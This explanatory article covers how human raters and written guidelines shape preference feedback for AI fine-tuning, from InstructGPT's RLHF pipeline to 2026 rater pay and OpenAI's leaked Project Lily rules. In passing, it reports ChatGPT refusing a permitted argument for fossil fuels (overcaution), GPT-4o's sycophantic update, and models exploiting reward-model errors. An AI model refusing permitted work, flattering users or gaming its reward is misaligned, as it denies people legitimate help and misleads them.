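# Expert Raters and Written Guidelines in Preference Feedback for AI Fine-Tuning

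## What is preference feedback, and who gives it?

Preference feedback is human judgement about which of an AI model's answers is better, or how good each one is. Companies use it to train the model. The raters who give this feedback are mostly contractors, and companies also call them labelers, annotators, reviewers or AI tutors. They work from written guidelines on what counts as a better answer. Early raters were mostly generalists, but by 2026 AI companies were also paying physicians, lawyers, physicists and programmers to rate answers.

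A chatbot needs this feedback because a company first trains its language model to predict what comes next in a great deal of text, which is a different task from answering someone helpfully. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of finishing the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned". From billions of such exercises, the model learns grammar, many facts, some reasoning ability and some of the biases in the text. But nobody knows how to write "a good answer" as a formula that a computer could optimise. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats preference data as a stand-in for such a formula. It works as well as it does partly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

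### From one pick to a trained model

The best-known way to use such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step in turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One of the paper's example prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

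First, contractors wrote model answers to such prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model can already produce a passable list of five ideas. It writes two lists, A and B, and a rater reads both, applies the guidelines and picks A. This choice records only that the rater judged A better than B. Lambert points out that both answers may be right or both wrong, and the model can still learn from the comparison. In practice, Ouyang and colleagues asked each rater to rank between four and nine answers, because ranking four yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36.

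The picks then go into a reward model. This is a second language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. Training pushes the number for the picked answer above the number for the rejected one. The link between rewards and picks is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If 71% of raters prefer A, then rA − rB = ln(0.71 / 0.29), or about 0.90. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding five to both rewards doesn't change it.

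The reward model is trained on individual picks, not on the 71% figure. For each pick, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that pick. With the gap at 0.90, the penalty is 0.34 for a pick of A and 1.24 for a pick of B. If 71 raters in 100 choose A, the average penalty is about 0.60. It would be 0.69 with a gap of zero and 0.71 with an overconfident gap of 2. Training therefore moves the gap towards the value that matches how often raters choose A.

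(The 71% comes from a real comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare the largest InstructGPT model with a GPT-3 of the same size that had worked examples in its prompt, and the raters preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, give or take four points. Those were ratings made to evaluate the models, across many prompts, so 0.90 is only a rough expression of one model's lead and not the gap for any single pair.)

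In the last step the raters drop out. The model receives fresh prompts and writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximises is, in simplified form,

reward − β × ln(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before this step)

The second term keeps the model close to where it started, and a larger β keeps it closer. Without this term, the model could learn to produce odd text that scores well because the reward model misjudges it. The researchers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process. Lambert considers such fresh data especially valuable, since each model has its own writing style and raters' choices between another model's answers carry over less well.

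Ouyang and colleagues had raters' rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and ran the reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Raters' judgements reach the finished model only through the reward model's predictions of what raters would prefer. Those predictions are decent but far from perfect. When the researchers trained reward models on four fifths of their raters and tested them on the remaining fifth, the models correctly predicted which response a rater preferred 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. Training amplifies the biases raters share as well as their good sense. Lambert lists several biases that are common in preference data, including preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that agree with the user.

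Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, skips the reward model but leaves the raters' task the same. It applies the same Bradley–Terry formula directly to the language model, raising the probability of the picked answer and lowering that of the rejected one, relative to the model's starting point.

Preference feedback comes in several forms. Lambert separates rankings, which order answers against each other, from ratings, which give each answer its own score, say from 1 to 5. Companies commonly train on rankings. Many interfaces also let raters mark how strong their preference is, either on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" or on an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used an eight-point scale in its early work but reduced the answers to A or B when training the reward model, which discarded the strength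 of each preference. Raters may also work from a rubric, a list of criteria that are each scored separately.

Preference feedback also comes from sources other than paid raters. Chatbot users supply it when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two answers. In mathematics, a program can often build a preference pair automatically from a correct answer and an incorrect one. AI graders, which are language models that apply the guidelines in place of a human rater, also supply comparisons.

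### Why companies write guidelines

A paid rater judges responses on the user's behalf. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their raters had not written the prompts and so might misread what the user meant. The researchers asked raters to infer the user's intention as best they could, and to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. The person who wrote the prompt about a career, for example, may want practical steps, encouragement, or permission to resign, and the rater has only one sentence to judge from.

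The company is absent too, and users sometimes clearly want an answer that it does not want its product to give. A rater with no instructions would have to decide alone how to judge such an answer. Forty raters might then apply forty policies, and the reward model would learn a blend of them that nobody had chosen. OpenAI explained in 2023 that it could not foresee every request, so its guidelines described a few categories instead of giving a rule for each request. Reviewers used the guidelines to rate possible outputs for a range of example prompts, and the model generalised from the ratings to requests that no reviewer had seen. The guidance ranged from concrete instructions, such as not to complete requests for illegal content, to much looser advice, such as to avoid taking a position on controversial topics. Staff met the reviewers weekly to answer questions and clarify the guidelines,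 which suggests that the text left some questions open.

Most companies buy preference data from outside suppliers and agree on the guidelines with them before collection starts. Lambert describes these guidelines as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks with a delivery each week. The first weeks are for working out what the buyer wants, and the buyer can expect to throw away a larger share of those batches. The aim is for the data to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

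The result is still not neutral. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

### What "expert" can mean

The word "expert" has three different meanings in preference feedback, and a claim that experts rated a model's answers is hard to assess without knowing which one is meant.

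"Expert" can mean that the rater passed a screening test for careful work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It tested them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting potentially harmful outputs, not for knowledge of medicine or law.

"Expert" can mean that the rater has been trained on the guidelines. The same contractors went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. After some months of this, a rater knows the company's policy the way an experienced examiner knows a marking scheme.

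"Expert" can also mean that the rater is professionally qualified in the subject, like a physician who sees at once that a recommended dose is too high. Strictly, only a rater chosen for knowledge of the field is an expert rater. A cardiologist on the first day of a project is an expert in medicine but a beginner with the guidelines, while a generalist with two years' practice may know the guidelines well but not medicine.

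Ouyang and colleagues provide a little evidence on what screening alone contributes. They had a separate group of raters from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, evaluate the finished models. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. But nearly half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing, such as a short story, where professional knowledge rarely decides which answer is better. The finding is probably weak evidence about questions that do require such knowledge, such as one on drug interactions.

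### The move to specialists

As models improved at everyday tasks, buyers turned towards raters who could judge harder ones. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the change abruptly in September 2025. Its largest team was made up of about 1,500 tutors who labelled data for the chatbot Grok. On a Thursday that month, the company asked them to take tests by the next morning in areas including coding, finance and medicine. On the Friday night it dismissed at least 500 of them, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which drew on reporting by Business Insider. xAI told them by email that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". At about the same time, it announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, and its website listed pay of $45 to $100 an hour for tutor roles.

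The episode is good evidence that xAI wanted specialists, but the company published no data on whether they gave better feedback. Generalists also still do this kind of work. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that experts made up only 30% of participants in October 2026 on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

### Suppliers and pay in 2026

Most specialists work for AI companies through intermediaries. One of the biggest is Mercor, a San Francisco firm founded in 2023. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, put its network at more than five million experts and its valuation at $20 billion in November 2026. The five million is best read as the size of the pool Mercor can draw on, because counts of people working are much smaller. In February, Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make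 $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) counted around 30,000 people paid hourly by Mercor, and in April, Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reported tens of thousands in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor's competitors include Surge AI, which investors valued at $25 billion in 2025, Turing, valued at $2.2 billion, Scale AI and Handshake AI.

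A handful of customers account for most of the money. Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run. These figures come from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the top customers. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports, citing a post by Foody, that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June. It is unclear how much of Mercor's revenue came from preference feedback, because its contractors also write rubrics and build tests, and the company sells practice environments for AI agents.

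Pay varies enormously. Recruiters in October 2026 were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, PYMNTS reported, citing Bloomberg. These are the eye-catching offers. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board that collects listings from dozens of platforms, showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150. The same site compares platforms field by field in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers the four weeks to 4 December:

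| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

These are advertised rates, which may differ from what people earn. Platforms that hire in different countries will pay differently, but geography does not explain all of the difference. Among law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Two datasets could both be labelled "rated by medical professionals" even though their raters came from very different labour markets.

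### How little is public

Outsiders can rarely check which kind of rater a company used or what its guidelines said. According to Advisor Perspectives, contractors work under heavy non-disclosure agreements. The standard terms of data contracts also often forbid the buyer to release the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model (one whose weights anyone can download) has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets of human preferences released for models are HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, from the chip maker NVIDIA. For the latest commercial models, even the balance between human and AI-generated preferences is unknown.

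Researchers who study how raters behave have relied heavily on ratings made to evaluate models, because these are published more often. Raters do much the same thing in evaluation as in training. They read the prompt, consult the instructions and judge the answer. But the conditions can differ, even within one project. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the final models.

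## What do the written instructions say, and how does a rater apply them?

OpenAI published a long excerpt from the instructions that InstructGPT's raters followed in 2022. It comes from the final evaluation of the models, in which truthfulness and harmlessness outranked helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues revised the text throughout the project, partly because some passages were confusing or inconsistent. The excerpt is dated, but few companies have published anything as detailed, so it still helps show how such instructions work.

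### Three definitions and a rule for conflicts

Raters read a user's request and several outputs, and judged how helpful, truthful and harmless each output was. OpenAI defines a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. Its examples of helpfulness include using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask even if they put it badly, not rambling, and not assuming that "the president" is the American one. An answer also shouldn't include invented facts about the user. If someone pastes in an email and asks for a polite reply, the reply shouldn't claim that they are busy now but free next weekend. But if someone asks for an email to Socrates, the answer can include whatever made-up context it needs.

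OpenAI told raters that a truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A summary, for example, should include only details from the original text. If the question is "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?", the answer should correct the false premise, not reply "It's not totally clear." Without that example, a rater might easily have mistaken the vague reply for the careful one.

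A harmless answer doesn't hurt people physically, psychologically or socially, and doesn't damage property, the environment or institutions that human wellbeing depends on. It avoids threats, biased language, bad practical advice and encouragement to break the law. Sexual or violent content counts against an answer if the user didn't ask for it.

These aims can conflict, so OpenAI added a rule for trade-offs. In most cases, raters had to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. A more helpful answer could still come first, but only if it met three conditions:

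- It was much more helpful than the other answer.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task did not seem to belong to a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

When two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, the rater had to decide which was more likely to harm the end user and rank that one lower, or mark a tie if the task didn't make this clear. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters imagine which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. OpenAI acknowledged that these trade-offs can be hard and told raters to use their best judgement.

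Raters had to fill in parts of the rule themselves, even though it looks like a procedure. The excerpt doesn't define "much" or "slightly", and the list of high-stakes domains ends in "etc."

### Where two careful raters can part

In an invented example, a user writes, "My landlord still has my deposit. Write an email asking for it back." Answer A is a firm, well-organised email with blanks for the amount and the date the tenancy ended. It also tells the landlord that the law allows 30 days to return a deposit, but the deadline depends on where the flat is, which the user hasn't mentioned. Answer B is two polite sentences asking for the money.

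Two raters, Rosa and Tim, compare the answers under the evaluation instructions.

1. They work out what the user wants. Both conclude that it is an email that gets the money back.
2. They compare helpfulness. Both find A much more helpful, because the user could fill in two gaps and send it. A meets the first condition.
3. They compare truthfulness and harmlessness. A gives a deadline that may be wrong. Both call this a small fault in a good email, although Tim hesitates, because the user might rely on the deadline. A meets the second condition.
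4. They decide whether the domain is high-stakes. Rosa sees a request for help with writing, so she applies the exception and ranks A first. Tim sees an email that cites the law in a dispute over money, which he considers legal advice. He goes back to the general rule and ranks B first, as the more truthful answer.

Both raters have read the instructions correctly. Imagining the customer assistant might have led them to agree, but OpenAI offered that test for borderline cases, and neither rater thinks this is one. A lawyer would do better at step 3, knowing that deadlines vary, but legal training wouldn't settle step 4, which depends on what OpenAI meant by "legal advice".

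Rosa and Tim would probably both have chosen A under the training instructions, which put helpfulness first. The same pair of answers could therefore enter the training data as a win for A and count in the final evaluation as a win for B. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch. They said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them would require deciding when the model should refuse a request. Acceptable risk varies by application, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests too. The researchers left those decisions to later work.

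### How OpenAI collected InstructGPT's ratings

The screening test for raters had four parts. Candidates flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text. They also ranked several answers by quality. The researchers compared both the flags and the rankings with their own. Candidates then wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

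The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. They made the final selection subjectively. Two of the four parts measured how closely a candidate's judgements already matched those of OpenAI's staff.

People using a test version of OpenAI's models wrote about four fifths of the prompts in the reward model's training data, and the raters wrote the rest. Raters flagged about 8% of these prompts as ambiguous. For each answer, the rater gave an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer made up facts, ignored the instruction, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. The rater then ranked all the answers to the prompt. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality but dropped tied pairs when it trained the reward model.

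Early in the project, raters also had to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with questions that a rater could answer by reading, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. The change was sensible, but under the trade-off rule, raters still had to guess which of two flawed answers was more likely to harm someone.

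Nineteen raters replied to an anonymous survey. Most were young and had degrees, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. All 19 said that the instructions had made their task clear, 11 of them strongly. Raters still disagreed on some judgements. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points).

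Surprisingly, the unscreened raters agreed more. They produced no training data, so their figure must come from evaluation, whereas the screened raters both produced training data and did evaluation. The gap may exist because the two groups judged different material under different priorities. The figures don't show that screening lowered agreement, but they give no evidence that it raised it.

### Project Lily: a rater's task in 2026

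OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), published as a draft in May, was a much broader document about how the company's models should behave. It was meant as guidelines for the researchers and raters who create RLHF data. OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form, though parts of it were based on the company's existing RLHF documentation.

A written standard does not guarantee that feedback will train a model to follow it. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of how well models follow their makers' published rules, notes that this behavior went against OpenAI's own specification. OpenAI attributed the change to poor weighting of feedback signals.

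Flattery was a central concern in the rater guidelines that leaked in September 2026. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts from an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors review ChatGPT conversations. A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard and works through three stages:

1. Read a real user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation.
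2. Summarise what the user is asking ChatGPT to do.
3. Rate and critique a set of responses that ChatGPT has generated.

InstructGPT's raters also had to infer what the user wanted, but Project Lily's reviewers have to write it down, which should make their disagreements easier to trace. In the deposit example, Rosa might have written "wants an email to the landlord" and Tim "wants help with a legal dispute". A supervisor could then see that Rosa and Tim had understood the request differently before they compared the answers.

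Under one guide, responses should show an understanding of the user's intent, give helpful and accurate assistance, and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on Cox's reporting, lists some faults that reviewers look for, including excessive "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy. ChatGPT also mustn't describe itself as though it were human. It may say that it found some information, but not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to" or tell a user that it knows what something is like.

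These rules are more specific than most of the 2022 instructions, and a reviewer can check for a banned phrase quickly. They can still be hard to apply together. When a user writes that their father has died, "I know what that's like" would be a natural, warm reply from a person, but the guidelines forbid it. The reviewer has to decide whether a more careful sentence is still warm enough, or whether a very warm one has become flattery. Tech Times UK reported that one reviewer called the work "very rote" but also complained that the rules keep changing and often clash.

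Accuracy counts for less in the reviewers' work than the guide's wording suggests. They flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade whether the information is correct, and Tech Times UK infers that other teams do that. If Answer A came up in Project Lily, reviewers would probably not catch its 30-day deadline. A high score there is therefore evidence of good style and a correct reading of the request, but only weak evidence that the answer is true.

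The two reports also leave it unclear whether OpenAI uses the scores to train a reward model, to compare model versions, or both. Cox describes contractors as training ChatGPT, while Tech Times UK calls the project an evaluation process.

Reviewers don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the user has asked ChatGPT about before, which may mention where the user lives. This can help with the rating, since a reviewer who knew the country could look up the deadline for returning a deposit, but it also reveals more about the user's life to a stranger. OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before the conversations reach reviewers. OpenAI also says the filter can miss unusual identifiers and can remove too much or too little when it has little context, especially in short texts.

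As a second safeguard, OpenAI's reviewers must escalate tasks that raise potential safety concerns or contain personal information. Applying this rule also takes judgement, because some of the summaries on the dashboard are themselves personal. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that Anthropic confirmed it also uses this kind of human review, for users who have switched the setting on, and that the company says it removes account identifiers first.

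### Rankings, scores and rubrics

Raters following the same guidelines can record their judgements in several ways, and each loses some information. Suppose Rosa scores two answers 6 and 5 out of 7, while a stricter colleague scores them 4 and 3. Both prefer the first answer, so a pairwise choice removes the difference in strictness, but it also hides that the colleague thought both answers mediocre.

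A rubric for the deposit email might require that it asks for the money, leaves room for the amount, keeps a civil tone and doesn't state a legal deadline without knowing the country. Rosa and Tim could probably agree on all four criteria. Whoever wrote the rubric would then have to settle their dispute by deciding how many points the legal deadline is worth. Physicians write criteria of this kind for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers.

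Companies train on comparisons partly because many researchers believe people compare answers more reliably than they score them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this belief on 720 prompts, each with two answers, drawn equally from the "helpful" and "harmless" parts of a public Anthropic dataset. Thirty-three computer science students rated the answers after an hour of training, with two students for each prompt. In one round they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other they chose A, B or neither, and marked whether the better answer was a little or much better. The same students judged the same prompts in both rounds, at different times and in a different order. The researchers collected these ratings to study the raters, and did not train a model on them.

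The table compares how well two students agreed in each format. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Agreement between two students | Separate scores | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one had none | 86% | 81% |
| Kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
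| Kappa for the full score | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Neither format was clearly better, so the experiment doesn't support the usual belief about pairwise choices. But students' choices matched the preferences implied by their own scores only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved "neither", but in 12% of cases the student preferred A in one format and B in the other.

The format also affected which prompts the students disagreed about. Dsouza and Kovatchev identified the cases where two students disagreed most, roughly one in ten with separate scores and one in eight with pairwise choices. The overlap between the two sets of prompts was 0.25, where 1 would mean the sets were identical. The researchers concluded that very few prompts are ambiguous in themselves, and that disagreement depends more on the format and on who is judging.

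This conclusion is slightly too strong. No group of students judged the prompts twice in the same format, so some of the inconsistency may come from people changing their minds from day to day. With only two students per prompt, one careless click can also turn an easy case into a disputed one. The experiment still shows that a company can't assume scores and choices are interchangeable, even when the agreement figures are similar.

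To see how far the choice of rater matters, Dsouza and Kovatchev also collected judgements from small language models of up to about eight billion parameters. In one test, they counted the answer whose wording a model predicted better as its preferred one. Most pairs of models agreed closely, with kappas above 0.8, but they almost never disagreed on the same prompts as the students, with an overlap below 0.07. The AI graders of 2026 are far more capable, so the size of this gap probably tells us little about them. The warning about agreement still applies, because similar raters can agree closely with each other and still differ from everyone else.

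### The rater's view or the company's

Dsouza and Kovatchev had asked the students to judge "quality" and left the word undefined because they wanted a range of interpretations. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach descriptive. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own views, so the results work like a detailed opinion survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply the one view the guidelines set out, even if they disagree with it. A researcher who wants to know how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive guidelines, while a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

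Whether guidelines are descriptive or prescriptive changes how to interpret disagreement between raters. Two raters who disagree under descriptive guidelines may both be right, and a majority vote discards the differences the researcher wanted to study. If the guidelines are prescriptive, either a rater has made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear, and someone should find out which.

Röttger and colleagues showed how much the instructions can matter. They divided 60 people at random into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to help them. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition. (These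 were labels for people's posts, not ratings of a model's answers.)

In the descriptive group, two people gave the same label 73.9% of the time on average, for a kappa of 0.20. With detailed guidelines, agreement was 93.7% and kappa was 0.78. The control group, which had only the short definition, did no better than the group with no definition, with 72.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.15. These two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that the control group fell back on their own opinions. A company that defines a good answer in a sentence or two may likewise get labels that reflect its raters' opinions instead of its policy.

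High agreement doesn't make the policy good, since twenty people can apply a bad definition consistently. Detailed guidelines are also hard to write. The writer needs to know both the subject and the material, and has to decide whose view to adopt, which is hardest on political questions. Facebook's moderation guidelines were 300 pages long in 2021. Raters need training to use such a document and time to look things up. Röttger and colleagues point out that even then, no guidelines cover every case, and raters fill the gaps with their own judgement.

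OpenAI's 2022 instructions combine both approaches. The definitions and the trade-off rule are prescriptive. The customer-assistant question, in which raters consider which answer they would rather receive, is descriptive, as is the final appeal to best judgement. Relying on raters' judgement is a reasonable way to handle cases that nobody foresaw, but it makes the 72.6% agreement rate hard to interpret. The ratings alone don't show how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes that better training could correct and how much comes from sincere differences that OpenAI had invited.

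Project Lily's list of forbidden phrases is prescriptive, while "appropriately warm" leaves more to the reviewer's judgment. An advantage of prescriptive guidelines is that outsiders can see which view the company chose and object to it, but only if the company publishes the guidelines. Outsiders learned of Project Lily's rules through a leak.

### Common flaws in guidelines

Many guidelines have unintended gaps. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, searched papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2022. Of 677 papers related to human evaluation, only 202, or about 30%, published their guidelines. These yielded 227 sets of instructions for evaluating computer-generated text. Two trained students checked each set for recurring flaws, and a third settled disagreements. The students found at least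 one flaw in 77% of the sets.

The researchers named seven types of flaw, plus a category for everything else. They illustrated the types with an invented guideline, in which raters rank four summaries of film reviews, one written by a person and three by computer.

| Flaw | How it appears in the film-review guideline |
|---|---|
| Ethical issues | It doesn't explain whether the reviewers are anonymous or gave consent |
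| Unconscious bias | The human-written summary always comes first, so raters may assume it is the best |
| Ambiguous definition | Raters can't tell whether to judge all four summaries against the reviews, or three against the human one |
| Unclear rating | It never explains terms such as "relevance" and "coherence" |
| Edge cases | It gives no advice for two equally good summaries |
| Prior knowledge | It assumes that raters can already use a particular annotation program |
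| Inflexible instructions | Raters must score sentence by sentence, although coherence belongs to the whole text |

Ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings were the most common flaws in the real, human-written guidelines. Ruan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, write 239 guidelines. These were flawed less often than the real ones, but more than half still had flaws, and they tended to be more needlessly rigid.

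The 77% figure describes academic guidelines for evaluating text, which averaged about 250 words, and not the longer documents that companies use to collect training data. The researchers identified flaws by reading the instructions and did not measure whether the flawed ones led to worse ratings. Their standard also suits prescriptive guidelines better than descriptive ones. For example, they marked as ambiguous a real guideline that told raters that the better caption for an image was a matter of "subjective judgement", but the guideline may have been meant to leave that choice to raters.

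OpenAI, a larger organisation, made such a mistake too, in its 2022 instructions for a separate evaluation. Raters scored a model's continuation of a sentence for toxicity and plausibility. The introduction gives both scores a scale from 0 to 2, but further down, the plausibility scale runs from 1 to 7, with 7 for an excellent continuation. The advice on ranking then treats an answer with a plausibility score of 2 as plausible, although 2 is near the bottom of the longer scale.

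The 2 is probably left over from an earlier draft, and most raters would have guessed what OpenAI meant. But a rater who took it literally would have accepted near-nonsense as plausible. Because the advice was to rank plausible answers mainly by how toxic they were, that rater would have ranked the near-nonsense above a sensible sentence that was slightly rude.

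## How are contested values written into the instructions?

Making a rating scale clearer doesn't settle questions on which people deeply disagree. If a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, one answer might argue for higher taxes and another against them. Raters who follow their own opinions will split along political lines, and the model will learn whichever opinion is more common among the raters the company happened to hire. Prescriptive guidelines can prevent this, but only if someone first decides what counts as a good answer.

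### OpenAI's "culture war" rules

OpenAI addressed contested values in its guidelines for the reviewers whose ratings helped train ChatGPT. It published the part on political and controversial topics in February 2023, after users had shared answers they considered biased. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, dates the guidelines to July 2022 and reports that OpenAI updated them that December, shortly after ChatGPT's release. One section covers "culture war" topics, such as abortion, homosexuality, transgender rights and "cultural conflicts based on values, morality, and lifestyle".

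The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces the advice that, on a controversial topic, the model should offer to describe the viewpoints of some people and movements and, where it can, break loaded questions into simpler factual ones. It shouldn't side with a political party or judge a group as good or bad. But it should generally write an argument for something if a user asks, unless the request is inflammatory or dangerous.

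In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, and the model should write it "without qualifiers". If one answer argues that cheap gas keeps poor households warm, and another makes the same case but adds a closing paragraph on climate change, a reviewer should prefer the first, whatever they think about climate policy. The model is neutral in the sense that it will argue for whichever side the user chooses, like a speechwriter who works for any party.

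There is an exception for atrocities. OpenAI defined "inflammatory or dangerous" as promoting ideas, actions or crimes that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery and terrorist attacks. The model shouldn't argue for these "from its own voice", although it may describe the arguments that historical people and movements made. If a user asks it to defend slavery, it could explain what slaveholders argued in the 1850s, but it shouldn't write a new argument for slavery.

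Loss of life is easier to check than offensiveness, so the definition probably helps reviewers agree, but they still have to interpret it. A literal-minded reviewer could class OpenAI's example as dangerous because air pollution from fossil fuels has killed a great many people. The example rules out that reading, but it doesn't help with a request to defend communism, the British Empire or the invasion of Iraq.

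The guidelines also listed "content attempting to influence the political process" as inappropriate. A persuasive essay on energy policy could fall under that heading, particularly in the week before an election. The reviewer would then have to decide whether to apply the ban or the fossil-fuel example.

ChatGPT did not always behave as the guidelines asked. Right-wing outlets accused OpenAI of liberal bias, and The Verge lists two of their examples. ChatGPT refused to write an argument for using more fossil fuels, which was the opposite of what the published guidelines required. It also said that using a racial slur was never morally permissible, even to disarm a nuclear bomb. OpenAI said that its guidelines explicitly state that reviewers should not favour any political group, and called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features".

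That defence is reasonable judging by the text alone, but it does not explain where the refusal came from. The model might have learned it from its original training text, from overcautious reviewers, or from feedback on harmful requests that it generalised too widely. OpenAI treated the reviewers themselves as a possible source of bias. It promised them clearer instructions on bias and controversial figures, and said it was working on publishing aggregate demographic information about them.

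### Other ways to handle disagreement

The simplest approach is to ban taking sides. Guidelines can also rank one value above another, as OpenAI did in 2022 when it told InstructGPT's evaluators to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in most cases. The May 2024 draft of its Model Spec was less definite. It gave the model three objectives: to assist the developer and user, benefit humanity, and reflect well on OpenAI. In *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that these were unranked and said he would have arranged them in a hierarchy.

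OpenAI wrote in its draft guidelines that objectives show which of two actions is better only in clear-cut cases. It therefore added firm rules that users could not override for high-stakes situations, and defaults that users could override for most other conflicts. It gave controversial topics as an example of a problem for which rules "simply aren't the right tool". A rater can easily apply a default when the user has expressed no preference. If the user has hinted at one, the rater also has to judge whether the hint was strong enough to override the default.

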